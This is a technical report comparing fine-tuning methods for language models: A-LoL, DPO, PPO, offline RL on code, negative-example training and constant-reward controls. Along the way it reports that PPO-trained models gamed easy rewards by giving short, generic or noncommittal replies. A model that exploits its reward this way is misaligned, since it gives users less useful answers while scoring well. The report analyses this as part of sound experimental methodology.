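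| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| NLL | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 |
| wBC | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 |
| Reward GOLD | 54.5 ± 0.3 | 44.2 |
| R-LoL | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 |
| A-LoL (ref. free) | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL seq. | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 |

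A-LoL beat the reference model by 12.6 points. Continued NLL training accounts for 7.2 of those points, or 57%. Moving from NLL to wBC adds 2.9 points, moving from wBC to A-LoL without importance weights adds 1.6, and adding the importance weights contributes the last 0.9. A-LoL therefore beat NLL by 5.4 points. Extra training and longer responses don't explain this gain, since A-LoL trained for 6,093 steps against NLL's 9,000 and its responses were about the same length.

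The smaller shares depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. Four of the arms, together with NLL, fit into a grid:

| Score in the weight | Without importance weight | With importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 (NLL) | Not tested |
| Reward | 54.8 (wBC) | 55.1 (R-LoL) |
| Advantage | 56.4 (A-LoL, ref. free) | 57.3 (A-LoL) |

The importance weight adds 0.3 points when the score is the reward and 0.9 when it is the advantage. Switching from reward to advantage adds 1.6 points without the importance weight and 2.2 with it. The 0.9-point gain is hard to tell from noise. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, a 95% interval for that gain runs from about −0.3 to 2.1.

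Filling the empty cell would show whether the importance weight helps without a reward. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related method that weights each token's supervised loss by likelihood ratios to prepare a model for later RL.

Even in this grid, the rows differ in several ways at once. The wBC arm weights the loss by the reward and also samples examples in proportion to it, so it effectively weights them by the squared reward. For the four responses in the previous section, this would raise the best one's share from 41% to 55%. Switching to the advantage then changes the weights, the sampling, the number of steps and the data, since A-LoL discards about 46,000 of the 143,000 preferred responses. The 1.6-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these changes. All the offline arms also used the same learning rate,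 0.0002, which may have suited some better than others.

The 7.2-point gain from NLL is specific to this reference model. A gain that large from further training on familiar data suggests that the public adapter was a weak starting point. Only 24.6% of the two-word sequences in its responses were distinct, compared with 33.6% after further NLL training and 47.1% in the preferred test responses. Part of the gain may therefore come from reduced repetition.

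### Other judges

The two reward models belong to the same OpenAssistant family, so they may share mistakes. If both overrate a certain style, a method that trains on one will score well on the other. NLL training doesn't use reward scores, so shared mistakes could exaggerate A-LoL's 5.4-point lead over it.

Baheti and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 and human annotators to compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data. They asked GPT-4 about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted only consistent answers. They required two of the three human annotators to agree. The table shows how often each model's response won, with ties not counted as wins.

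| Model | Helpful, GPT-4 | Helpful, people | Safe, GPT-4 | Safe, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 24.3% | Not tested | 35.8% | Not tested |
| DPO | 41.2% | 47.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
| A-LoL seq. | 54.7% | 49.3% | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| A-LoL KL | 45.4% | 48.9% | 66.2% | 53.5% |

GPT-4 clearly preferred A-LoL's responses to the reference model's, which is good evidence that the whole procedure improved them. But neither GPT-4 nor the annotators judged the NLL or wBC models, so their evaluations can't be used to confirm that A-LoL's lead over those models is real.

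The A-LoL experiments also suggest that small differences in average reward aren't reliable. DPO scored 1.3 points higher than A-LoL on the reward model, but GPT-4 rated A-LoL's responses helpful more often, with about 250 judgments for each. A-LoL KL had the highest reward of the four variants in the main experiment, but GPT-4 rated it less helpful than the other two variants it judged. DPO's responses were 58% longer than A-LoL's and often repeated themselves, which the reward model may not have penalised enough.

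The human results are too noisy to rank DPO and A-LoL. Annotators reached a majority on only 43 to 49 safety comparisons per model, so one standard error there is about 7 percentage points. They preferred A-LoL on helpfulness and DPO on safety, but both differences are within the noise.

### The weak PPO run

PPO's average reward of 48.0 was 3.9 points below NLL's, although it trained for 2.6 times as many steps as the offline methods and took about six days. This doesn't show that on-policy training is worse than training on a fixed dataset. The PPO models learned to give very short, cautious replies, such as saying they didn't understand the question. They scored 64.0 on conversations that test for harmful answers, almost the same as A-LoL's 64.3, but only between 39.7 and 45.9 on requests for help, where A-LoL scored between 50.3 and 61.1.

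Baheti and colleagues tried four learning rates for PPO, tuning on one seed. They conclude that PPO needs a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model. The starting model especially handicapped PPO, which began at 44.7 and had to learn from its own responses, while NLL could copy better ones from the dataset. Starting PPO from the NLL model would have been a fairer test.

The online DPO result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is better evidence about the value of new samples, because Swamy and colleagues matched the online and offline arms closely and spent a lot of time tuning the offline one.

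### Learning from downvoted replies

Baheti and colleagues also tested whether A-LoL can learn from poor data. They trained DialoGPT, a dialogue model with 355 million parameters, on either 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies or 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, probability of upvotes and word variety. They also tested A-LoL on two tasks with other kinds of noisy data, predicting the causes and effects of everyday situations and holding a conversation based on a given passage. For the conversation task, they used either the original responses, many of which were unfaithful to the passage, or a smaller set that people had corrected.

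| Training data | Reference | NLL | wBC | A-LoL (ref. free) | A-LoL | Discarded by A-LoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, upvoted | 2.93 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 36% |
| Reddit, downvoted | 2.87 | No gain | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 48% |
| Everyday situations | 84.6 | No gain | 88.5 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 32% |
| Conversations, original | 2.52 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 39% |
| Conversations, corrected | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.94 | 10% |

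"No gain" means that further NLL training didn't raise the validation reward, so Baheti and colleagues left that arm out of the test.

A-LoL scored 3.14 when trained on downvoted replies, almost as high as when trained on upvoted ones and well above NLL training on upvoted replies. The two reference models differed by only 0.06 points, so the datasets differed little by the five scorers' measure, which makes this result less impressive. Baheti and colleagues acknowledge that A-LoL wouldn't help if nearly all the data were bad, because most examples would then have negative advantages.

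The Reddit reward is also easy to exploit. PPO reached 3.06 on both datasets, above NLL, by giving short, generic replies that were fluent and safe but ignored the comment. The share of distinct words in its output fell from 13.7% to 1.2% when it trained on upvoted replies. Since the same five scores were used for both the training reward and the test result, A-LoL's higher score isn't strong evidence of better conversation either.

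NLL training accounts for more than half of A-LoL's gain on the assistant data but about a tenth or less on the other tasks, which supports the view that the assistant reference model was undertrained. The importance weight adds little on any task. Outside the assistant experiment, the largest improvement usually comes with the switch from reward to advantage, when A-LoL also starts discarding examples.

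### The arm that would separate filtering from weighting

A-LoL might work mainly because it removes bad examples. A researcher could test this by training a model with plain NLL on the roughly 97,000 assistant examples with positive advantages, sampling them equally. This is the selection baseline from earlier, except that the threshold depends on the prompt. If this model also scored about 57, the graded weights would add nothing. If it stayed near 52, filtering would explain very little of the gain.

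In their appendix, Baheti and colleagues compare sampling by advantage with random sampling, both with and without the negative-advantage examples, and test different clipping ranges. Sampling by advantage and removing the negative-advantage examples each improved results. But all of these variants still multiply the loss by the advantage, so none isolates the effect of filtering.

Some indirect evidence suggests that filtering matters. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages and judged 26 unsafe, two inappropriate and the other 22 of low quality. Ordinary NLL training would have taught the model to copy all of them.

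On the conversation task, A-LoL beat NLL by 0.28 points on the original data but by only 0.05 on the corrected data, where there was less to filter out. NLL trained on the corrected data scored 2.89, higher than A-LoL's 2.83 on the original data, which suggests that cleaning the data can help at least as much as using A-LoL on noisy data. The comparison is imperfect because people rewrote the bad responses instead of removing them, and the test data came from the corrected dataset.

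### Later work on code

Programming datasets suit offline methods because they often contain many correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Researchers can then estimate the expected reward from other solutions, without a value network. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with existing Python solutions, mostly human-written, and included a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) arm.

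They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on groups of four solutions, each with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, one that failed its tests earned −0.1, and one that didn't compile earned −1. Their simplest method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other three solutions from each solution's reward. A second version uses the group advantage from GRPO, and a third uses the exponential of that advantage, which makes every weight positive. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt.

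| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| SFT | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| RLOO | 7.0 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Group advantage | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Exponential of group advantage | 7.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 |

SFT gave the best result on introductory problems. On interview problems, it gained 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 for the group advantage. SFT failed to improve the model only on competition problems, where the group advantage raised the score from 1.42% to 2.67%. Wu and colleagues describe this gain of 1.25 percentage points as an 88% improvement. With 10 attempts per problem, the group advantage raised the competition score from 8.2% to 11.5%, while SFT lowered it to 6.3%.

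The smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model solved almost nothing before training. SFT raised its scores to 1.94% on introductory problems and 1.87% on interview problems. The exponential weights gave similar results, 1.67% and 2.15%, but the two methods with negative weights stayed below 0.6% on both. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need a different reward scale. Another possibility is that the exponential makes the method behave like SFT, although it still trains on wrong solutions. In a group with one correct solution and three that fail their tests, the three together get about 23% of the total weight.

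Wu and colleagues didn't search systematically over learning rates or report how much results varied between seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise. The SFT arm is still useful, because without it the whole gain on interview problems would seem to come from the reward.

Some of the same researchers tested offline RLOO more widely in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026). They trained six code models on 8,321 solutions to 609 problems, starting directly from the base models. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, they report increases of 48% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both increases are relative to the base models, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of training on more Python code.

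The models collapsed with longer training. At its best learning rate, the smallest model peaked after four epochs and solved no MBPP problems by the seventh. Anand and colleagues link the collapse to a sharp rise in the variance of the log-probabilities the model gives to tokens in the dataset. The variance stayed below 0.12 at low learning rates but passed 3,000 in two runs that collapsed. Their loss gives bad solutions negative weights, without clipping or a penalty for drift, so it has no lower limit. A-LoL avoids this problem by discarding bad solutions.

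The best learning rate and number of epochs differed between models. Anand and colleagues show how these settings affect results on MBPP itself, so part of the reported increase may come from choosing the settings that did best on the test.

### Later work on conversations and robots

In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) apply reward weighting to conversations in which a model can answer or ask a clarifying question. Their derivation, like A-LoL's, starts from rewards corrected by a probability ratio. Because the model that produced the logged conversations is often unknown, they turn the problem into reward-weighted fine-tuning, which is closer to wBC than to A-LoL. They present it as an alternative to methods based on SFT and DPO.

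In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared their method, VAR, directly with the older A-LoL. VAR uses the exponential weights derived in the previous section but keeps the factor Z(x), which Peng and colleagues left out, so an example's weight is exp(r/β)/Z(x).

Z(x) is difficult to estimate, and the published formula has a problem. For each prompt, Du and colleagues use all the responses in the current batch, most of which answer other prompts, and multiply each exponentiated reward by the response's probability under the reference model. A response to another prompt normally has a tiny probability given this one, so the prompt's own response dominates the estimate. Its reward then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels out. The code may scale the probabilities in a way that avoids this. Training with shuffled rewards would show whether the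 rewards affect the result.

Du and colleagues trained two models on the highest-rated responses to 10,000 prompts and averaged their scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning.

| Model | Before training | DPO | A-LoL | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 13.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 68.4 |

They selected data for an SFT arm too, but the comparison gives no SFT scores, so it can't show how much of the gain would have come from imitating the same highly rated responses. The Qwen result also depends on one test, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. All three methods raised the score on it from 29.3 to between 53 and 61, but most of that increase could come from learning the expected answer format. On the other three tests, VAR lowered the average from 72.6 to 70.8.

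Du and colleagues also report that VAR matched or beat GRPO on assistant conversations and trained more than four times as fast per epoch. With Llama3.2-3B, GRPO after SFT scored 60.3 and VAR without SFT scored 61.5. But DPO after SFT scored 69.0 on the same model and test, so the GRPO run was probably weak, as PPO was in Baheti and colleagues' experiment. These scores came from the same reward model that supplied VAR's weights.

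*OGPO* (2026) uses a more careful design to fine-tune models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Its exponential advantage weights are capped at 20. A separate value model supplies them during training and is not used when the robot acts. The offline arm has the same data preprocessing, starting model and optimisation settings as the SFT baseline, so a difference between the arms is much easier to attribute to the weights.

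## Training against bad outputs

The baselines so far learn almost entirely from good responses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards wrong answers, and reward-weighted training still teaches the model to imitate them, but with less weight. PPO and GRPO train the model to make them less likely. When one of these methods beats RFT, the gain may come from the negative examples rather than the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. A supervised loss can also train against bad outputs. In tests by Samineni and colleagues, for example, adding wrong responses to supervised training closed much of its gap to GRPO on school mathematics.

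### Two ways to lower a probability

Ordinary negative log-likelihood (NLL) training minimises −log p, which raises the probability p of a token. Two different losses lower it:

- **Unlikelihood training** minimises −log(1 − p).
- **Gradient ascent on the NLL** minimises log p, which is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.

Both fall as p falls, but they push hardest at opposite ends. A network first gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the derivative of each loss with respect to p gives the size of the push on the logit:

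| Loss | Size of the push | p = 0.9 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent on the NLL | 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hard against a bad token that the model is likely to produce and almost stops once the token is rare. Gradient ascent starts gently and pushes harder as the token becomes rarer. Its loss also has no lower limit, so training on a fixed dataset keeps pushing against the same bad tokens every epoch. The code models that Anand and colleagues trained with unlimited negative weights collapsed in this setting.

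One remedy is to reduce the weight on bad outputs as training proceeds. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making a model forget private or harmful text. NPO uses gradient ascent, but gives a response less weight once its probability has fallen well below the reference model's.

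On-policy training limits the problem in another way, because the model must sample a bad token before training can push against it. A token with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once in 100 samples, so the average push from sampling it is about 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. An offline arm with negative weights lacks this limit, so it needs a safeguard that an on-policy arm may not.

Lowering one token's probability also raises the others. Under gradient ascent, each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose a bad token has a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives have 0.4 and 0.1. One step of size 1 changes these to about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. Most of the lost probability goes to the more likely alternative, which helps only if that alternative is better than the bad token.

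### Confident, harmless tokens

A wrong solution contains many tokens that aren't wrong, such as commas, spaces and numbers copied from the question. The model often gives these a probability close to 1, where unlikelihood training pushes hardest. For a comma with a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.99 under unlikelihood training and 0.01 under gradient ascent.

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue from the formula for the unlikelihood loss that using it destabilises training and damages basic language skills. The loss grows without limit as a token's probability approaches 1, but its gradient with respect to that token's logit never exceeds 1. The danger is therefore probably a near-maximum push on many tokens that should stay as they are, rather than one enormous update.

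Their own method prompts a copy of the model to make mistakes, for example by acting as a careless reasoner, and penalises only tokens that this prompt makes more probable. They also replace the unlikelihood loss with 1/(2 − p), where p is the token's probability. This loss has a small gradient when p is near 0 or 1. The gradient on the token's logit is about 0.07 at p = 0.9 and 0.0025 at p = 0.01, before the method scales it by how much the prompt raised the token's probability. Another term keeps the model close to its reference, and training collapsed without it.

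This method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests by 7.5 points without using correct answers. But the gain may have little to do with identifying mistakes. When Pei and colleagues replaced the careless-reasoner prompt with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the method still performed competitively. The trained model also used words of self-correction, such as "Wait", about twice as often as before on three competition tests. Training against almost any disturbed version of the model may encourage it to check its work, which would be useful but would not be evidence that it learned from particular errors.

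### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) always pairs a bad response with a good one. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and β is a positive constant. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the preferred response has gained, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. It is zero at the start, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69.

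DPO gives the two responses weights of equal size and opposite sign. Both weights shrink as the difference grows, which slows the updates in a way that plain gradient ascent does not. With β = 0.1, the weights fall to about 1% of their starting size once the difference reaches 50.

But the loss depends only on the difference, so the preferred response can become less probable too. Suppose its log-probability falls by 2 while the rejected response's falls by 7. The difference rises to 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47. Training appears to be working, although the preferred response is only 14% as probable as before.

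*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that training on pairs of responses can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. When both responses start with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. After they diverge, they often contain similar steps in slightly different contexts. The network represents these steps in similar ways, so pushing down the rejected response can also lower the preferred one. The lost probability goes to outputs that aren't in the pair and may be worse than either. It makes sense to record the preferred response's log-probability during training as well as the loss.

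Wang and colleagues split the DPO update into its positive and negative parts and measured whether each part moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. On prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from the positive part. On related prompts from another dataset, the positive part contributed more early in training and the negative part contributed more later. Removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered the win rate, even though each part was then moving the model away from the final responses. The value of negative examples can therefore depend on the effect of the positive ones at that point in training, and an experiment that trains on negatives alone can't fully measure it.

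### Positives only against negatives only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves most directly in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight fresh responses per prompt. A correct response earned +1 and a wrong one −1. One arm trained only on the correct responses and another only on the wrong ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

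| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positives only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negatives only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
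| Both, with positives at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, GRPO raised pass@1 by 13.1 points. Training only on wrong responses raised it by 12.5 points, which brought the model within a point of both PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct responses raised it by 10.9 points.

The positives-only arm fell below the untrained model on all three tests at 256 attempts, and on MATH it was already behind at four. The negatives-only arm matched or beat the untrained model everywhere, and it beat PPO and GRPO at 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues link this to entropy, which dropped quickly with positives only but stayed close to its starting level with negatives only.

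The AIME figures at 256 attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap between training only on negatives and GRPO is one problem. The MATH results are much more reliable because that test set is far larger.

The near-tie on single attempts is also less surprising than it seems. For any prompt, the probabilities of a correct response and a wrong one add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The positives-only and negatives-only updates would therefore be identical if each update could average over every possible response.

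The two arms differ because each update uses only a few samples. A positive update raises the probability of the correct solutions that the model happened to sample and lowers the probability of everything else, including other correct solutions. A negative update lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes and redistributes it among all other responses. After many updates, positive training concentrates probability on a few solutions, while negative training keeps more solutions available. Training details also affect the arms differently. For example, dropping half the responses changes the size of the updates, and clipping acts differently on positive and negative weights.

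The same verifier labels correct and wrong responses, so these results show how well each kind of update uses those labels. They don't show that wrong responses contain information that correct ones lack. The comparison with GRPO and PPO has another weakness, because both methods had a small KL penalty and the single-sign arms had none.

The contrast was clearer with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained in its "non-thinking" mode, where it answers without a long chain of reasoning first. Penalizing wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, while rewarding correct answers alone made it worse. But the model already scored 94.5% in its "thinking" mode without further training, so both successful methods seem to have brought out an ability it already had.

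Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of updates. Training on both correct and incorrect responses, with the correct ones at a tenth of the usual weight, avoided the decline. The experiments used only Qwen models, and random rewards have greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in other work, so these results may not carry over to other model families.

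### What wrong responses do inside GRPO

GRPO always trains on both correct and incorrect responses, and the negative advantages it gives some responses can interfere with the positive ones it gives others. To measure this, Deng and colleagues reset the model before each question, made a single GRPO update, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They tested three models with 0.5 billion or 1.5 billion parameters. The log-probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others. When they set all negative advantages to zero, the gains were several times larger for many questions.

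The affected questions often had wrong responses that were almost right. One problem is to count the odd numbers among the primes below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly and explains the method, then leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in that response the same negative advantage, including those in the correct steps.

Accuracy after full training doesn't suggest that the negative weights do more harm than good. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five mathematics tests before training, 39.8% after training with positives only, and 41.1% after ordinary GRPO, which keeps the negative weights. Raising the probability of sampled correct responses as much as possible didn't give the best model.

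By this estimate, training on the positive examples alone achieves 94% of GRPO's gain, and including the negative ones adds 1.3 points. The 1.3-point difference is uncertain because about half of it comes from GRPO solving one more AIME 2024 problem than the positives-only arm.

Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong responses that most lowered the probability of correct responses. This raised the average from 41.1% to 41.9% on the same model, though one extra AIME problem again accounted for most of the difference. On four other combinations of model and training data, the improvement over GRPO ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 points. The improvements are consistent, but each is small enough that it would take several training seeds to confirm.

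### Which failures are worth training against

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether convincing mistakes teach a model more than obvious ones. The researchers used GRPO to train a separate model to give wrong answers, with extra reward for reasoning that a reward model rated highly. They then used DPO to train the model they wanted to improve, which had already been through RL, to prefer its own correct answers to these wrong ones.

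The table compares this with other ways of using wrong responses after RL. The figures are average scores on seven tests of mathematics and science. They were recalculated from the individual results because the paper's averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Further training after RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
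| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO, with wrong answers from rejection sampling | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, with deliberately plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible wrong answers improved all three models, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract claims an average improvement of 2.03%, which these scores don't support. Ordinary wrong answers sometimes lowered scores by much more, including 4.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. A researcher who tested only ordinary wrong answers might mistakenly conclude that negative examples never help.

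The labels mattered, though. In another experiment, Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to the 7-billion-parameter model, without RL first. Using plausible wrong answers as the rejected responses raised its average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 34.5. When they removed the requirement that the rejected responses be wrong, many of these well-written responses could have been correct, and the average fell to 27.0.

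These results are hard to reconcile fully with Deng and colleagues' finding that almost-correct responses interfere most with correct ones. A plausible mistake closely resembles a correct solution, which may make it both informative and harmful. The net effect probably depends on whether training can penalise the mistake without penalising the good steps around it.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, try to separate the two. They divide each wrong response into steps and use two judges, a large language model and a model trained to score reasoning steps, to check whether each step is correct. If both judges rate a step correct, its tokens get a smaller penalty, or even a reward. This could make better use of negative examples, but the judges also add information that the original reward didn't contain. A fair comparison would give the other arms the same judgements.

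Yang and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on a large set of reasoning examples. RFT on the model's own correct responses lowered its AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and every method that also used wrong responses beat RFT. They suspect that the model had already seen many of the questions. As with Olmo 3, the comparison therefore has to include the unchanged model.

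### Imitating wrong answers

All of these methods, except supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on wrong solutions, train the model away from wrong responses. Yang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate them. They took solutions from a public dataset made with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and built two training sets of 19,000 responses each. Both sets had the same questions, but every final answer was correct in one set and wrong in the other. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base on each set with ordinary SFT.

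| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained on wrong answers | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The model trained to imitate only wrong answers scored 31.7 points higher than the comparison model on AIME 2024 and 20.7 points higher on AIME 2025. These gains are 74% and 79% of those from training on correct answers. Selecting for correctness added the remaining 11.1 and 5.4 points.

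The comparison model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is a separately fine-tuned version of the base model that both trained models started from. The table has no score for the base model itself, so the 31.7 points don't measure the gain from training. The gap between the two trained models is more reliable, because they had the same starting point, questions and number of examples.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to useful steps inside the wrong solutions, where the model often checks its work or tries another approach. The style of the data could also explain much of the result. R1 writes long solutions that return to earlier steps, and a model can learn that habit even from solutions with wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training on the same solutions paired with the wrong questions would help separate them, because it would keep the style but remove most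 of the useful mathematics.

Imitating wrong solutions doesn't always help. In experiments by Di and colleagues, it lowered the average score for all three models, which had already been through RL. Wrong solutions may be useful mainly when they introduce a way of working the model hasn't learned yet. If the training data come from a stronger model, an SFT arm trained on that model's wrong answers shows how much of a gain could have come without correct answers.

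### The arms to run

To find out whether an RL gain comes from negative examples, a researcher can add three simple arms to the comparison:

| Arm | Weight on correct responses | Weight on wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Positives only | +1 | 0 |
| Negatives only | 0 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | −1 |
| The RL algorithm | Its advantage | Its advantage |

All four arms should sample from the current model equally often and use the same prompts, number of rollouts, clipping and KL penalty. The positives-only arm is then the same as RFT with fresh samples. Each arm also needs its own learning rate and stopping point, chosen using validation data.

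Suppose the invented model from the start of the report rises from 45 to 53 with positive examples only (RFT), to 56 with both positive and negative examples, and to 57 with GRPO. The negative examples then add 3 points, and the rest of GRPO adds 1. Without the arm that uses both kinds of example, the whole 4-point lead over RFT would look like an advantage of GRPO.

The negatives-only arm doesn't belong in that subtraction, because its gain overlaps with the gain from training on positives alone. In Zhu and colleagues' MATH results, the separate gains of 10.9 and 12.5 points add up to far more than GRPO's 13.1. The arm can show whether penalties alone are enough, and whether they preserve the variety that positive examples tend to remove, so it makes sense to report pass@k for a large k as well as pass@1.

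With a fixed preference dataset, the corresponding arms are NLL training on the preferred responses, a negative loss on the rejected ones, and DPO on both. The negative loss needs a limit, such as NPO's shrinking weight. Otherwise the model may collapse because of the loss function, and the result would be little evidence of whether the rejected responses were worth learning from.

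## Replacing the reward with a random or constant one

Unlike the earlier baselines, which change how training uses the reward, control rewards keep the algorithm the same and remove information from the reward. If the model still improves as much as with the original reward, the gain probably didn't depend on the reward being higher for good responses than for bad ones.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a network to translate German into English, then trained it further with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72, a gain of 0.41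 points compared with 0.42.

### How a constant reward sharpens a model

REINFORCE makes each sampled token more probable, in proportion to its reward. With a constant reward, the effects of raising different tokens' probabilities cancel on average. But a real update uses only a few samples, so these effects don't cancel.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, and takes a step of size 1 with a reward of 1. If it samples the likelier token, that token's probability rises to 81%. If it samples the other, that token's probability rises to 63% and the likelier token's falls to 37%. The average change in the logits is zero, but the larger of the two probabilities rises from 70% to about 76% on average. The model becomes more confident without learning which token is better, and the token that started with the higher probability is more likely to gain.

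Choshen and colleagues took 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model and applied one REINFORCE step to each with a constant reward. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the ten most probable tokens usually gained probability. They call this the peakiness effect. In the translation experiment with the real reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

Sharpening can improve translations because the translation model's first choice was already right in about two thirds of cases. Correcting a wrong first choice is much harder. In one simulation, the right token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the right token the most probable only if it had started in second place. When the translation model's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the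 time.

The gain was small, however, and the constant-reward run probably still used some information about quality, because Choshen and colleagues tuned the learning rate on development data and used early stopping. Both can favour a better model even when the reward doesn't. They still give several reasons to believe that the improvements in their translation experiments came from artefacts such as the peakiness effect rather than the reward.

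A researcher can check for sharpening without training by lowering the starting model's sampling temperature, which also concentrates probability on its preferred tokens. If that raises the score as much as RL does, the RL gain may come entirely from sharpening.

### Building the controls

Researchers can remove the information from a reward in several ways, and the same control can have very different effects in different algorithms.

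| Control | Reward for each response | In weighted behaviour cloning (wBC) | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same number | Ordinary NLL training | Every advantage is zero |
| Coin flip | 0 or 1 at random | NLL training on a random half of the data | Random advantages in almost every group |
| Shuffled | A real reward that belongs to another response | The same spread of weights, unrelated to quality | The same set of advantages, given to random responses |
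| Yoked | The reward that a twin run earned at the same point | Not applicable to a fixed dataset | The twin's advantages, whatever the model answers |

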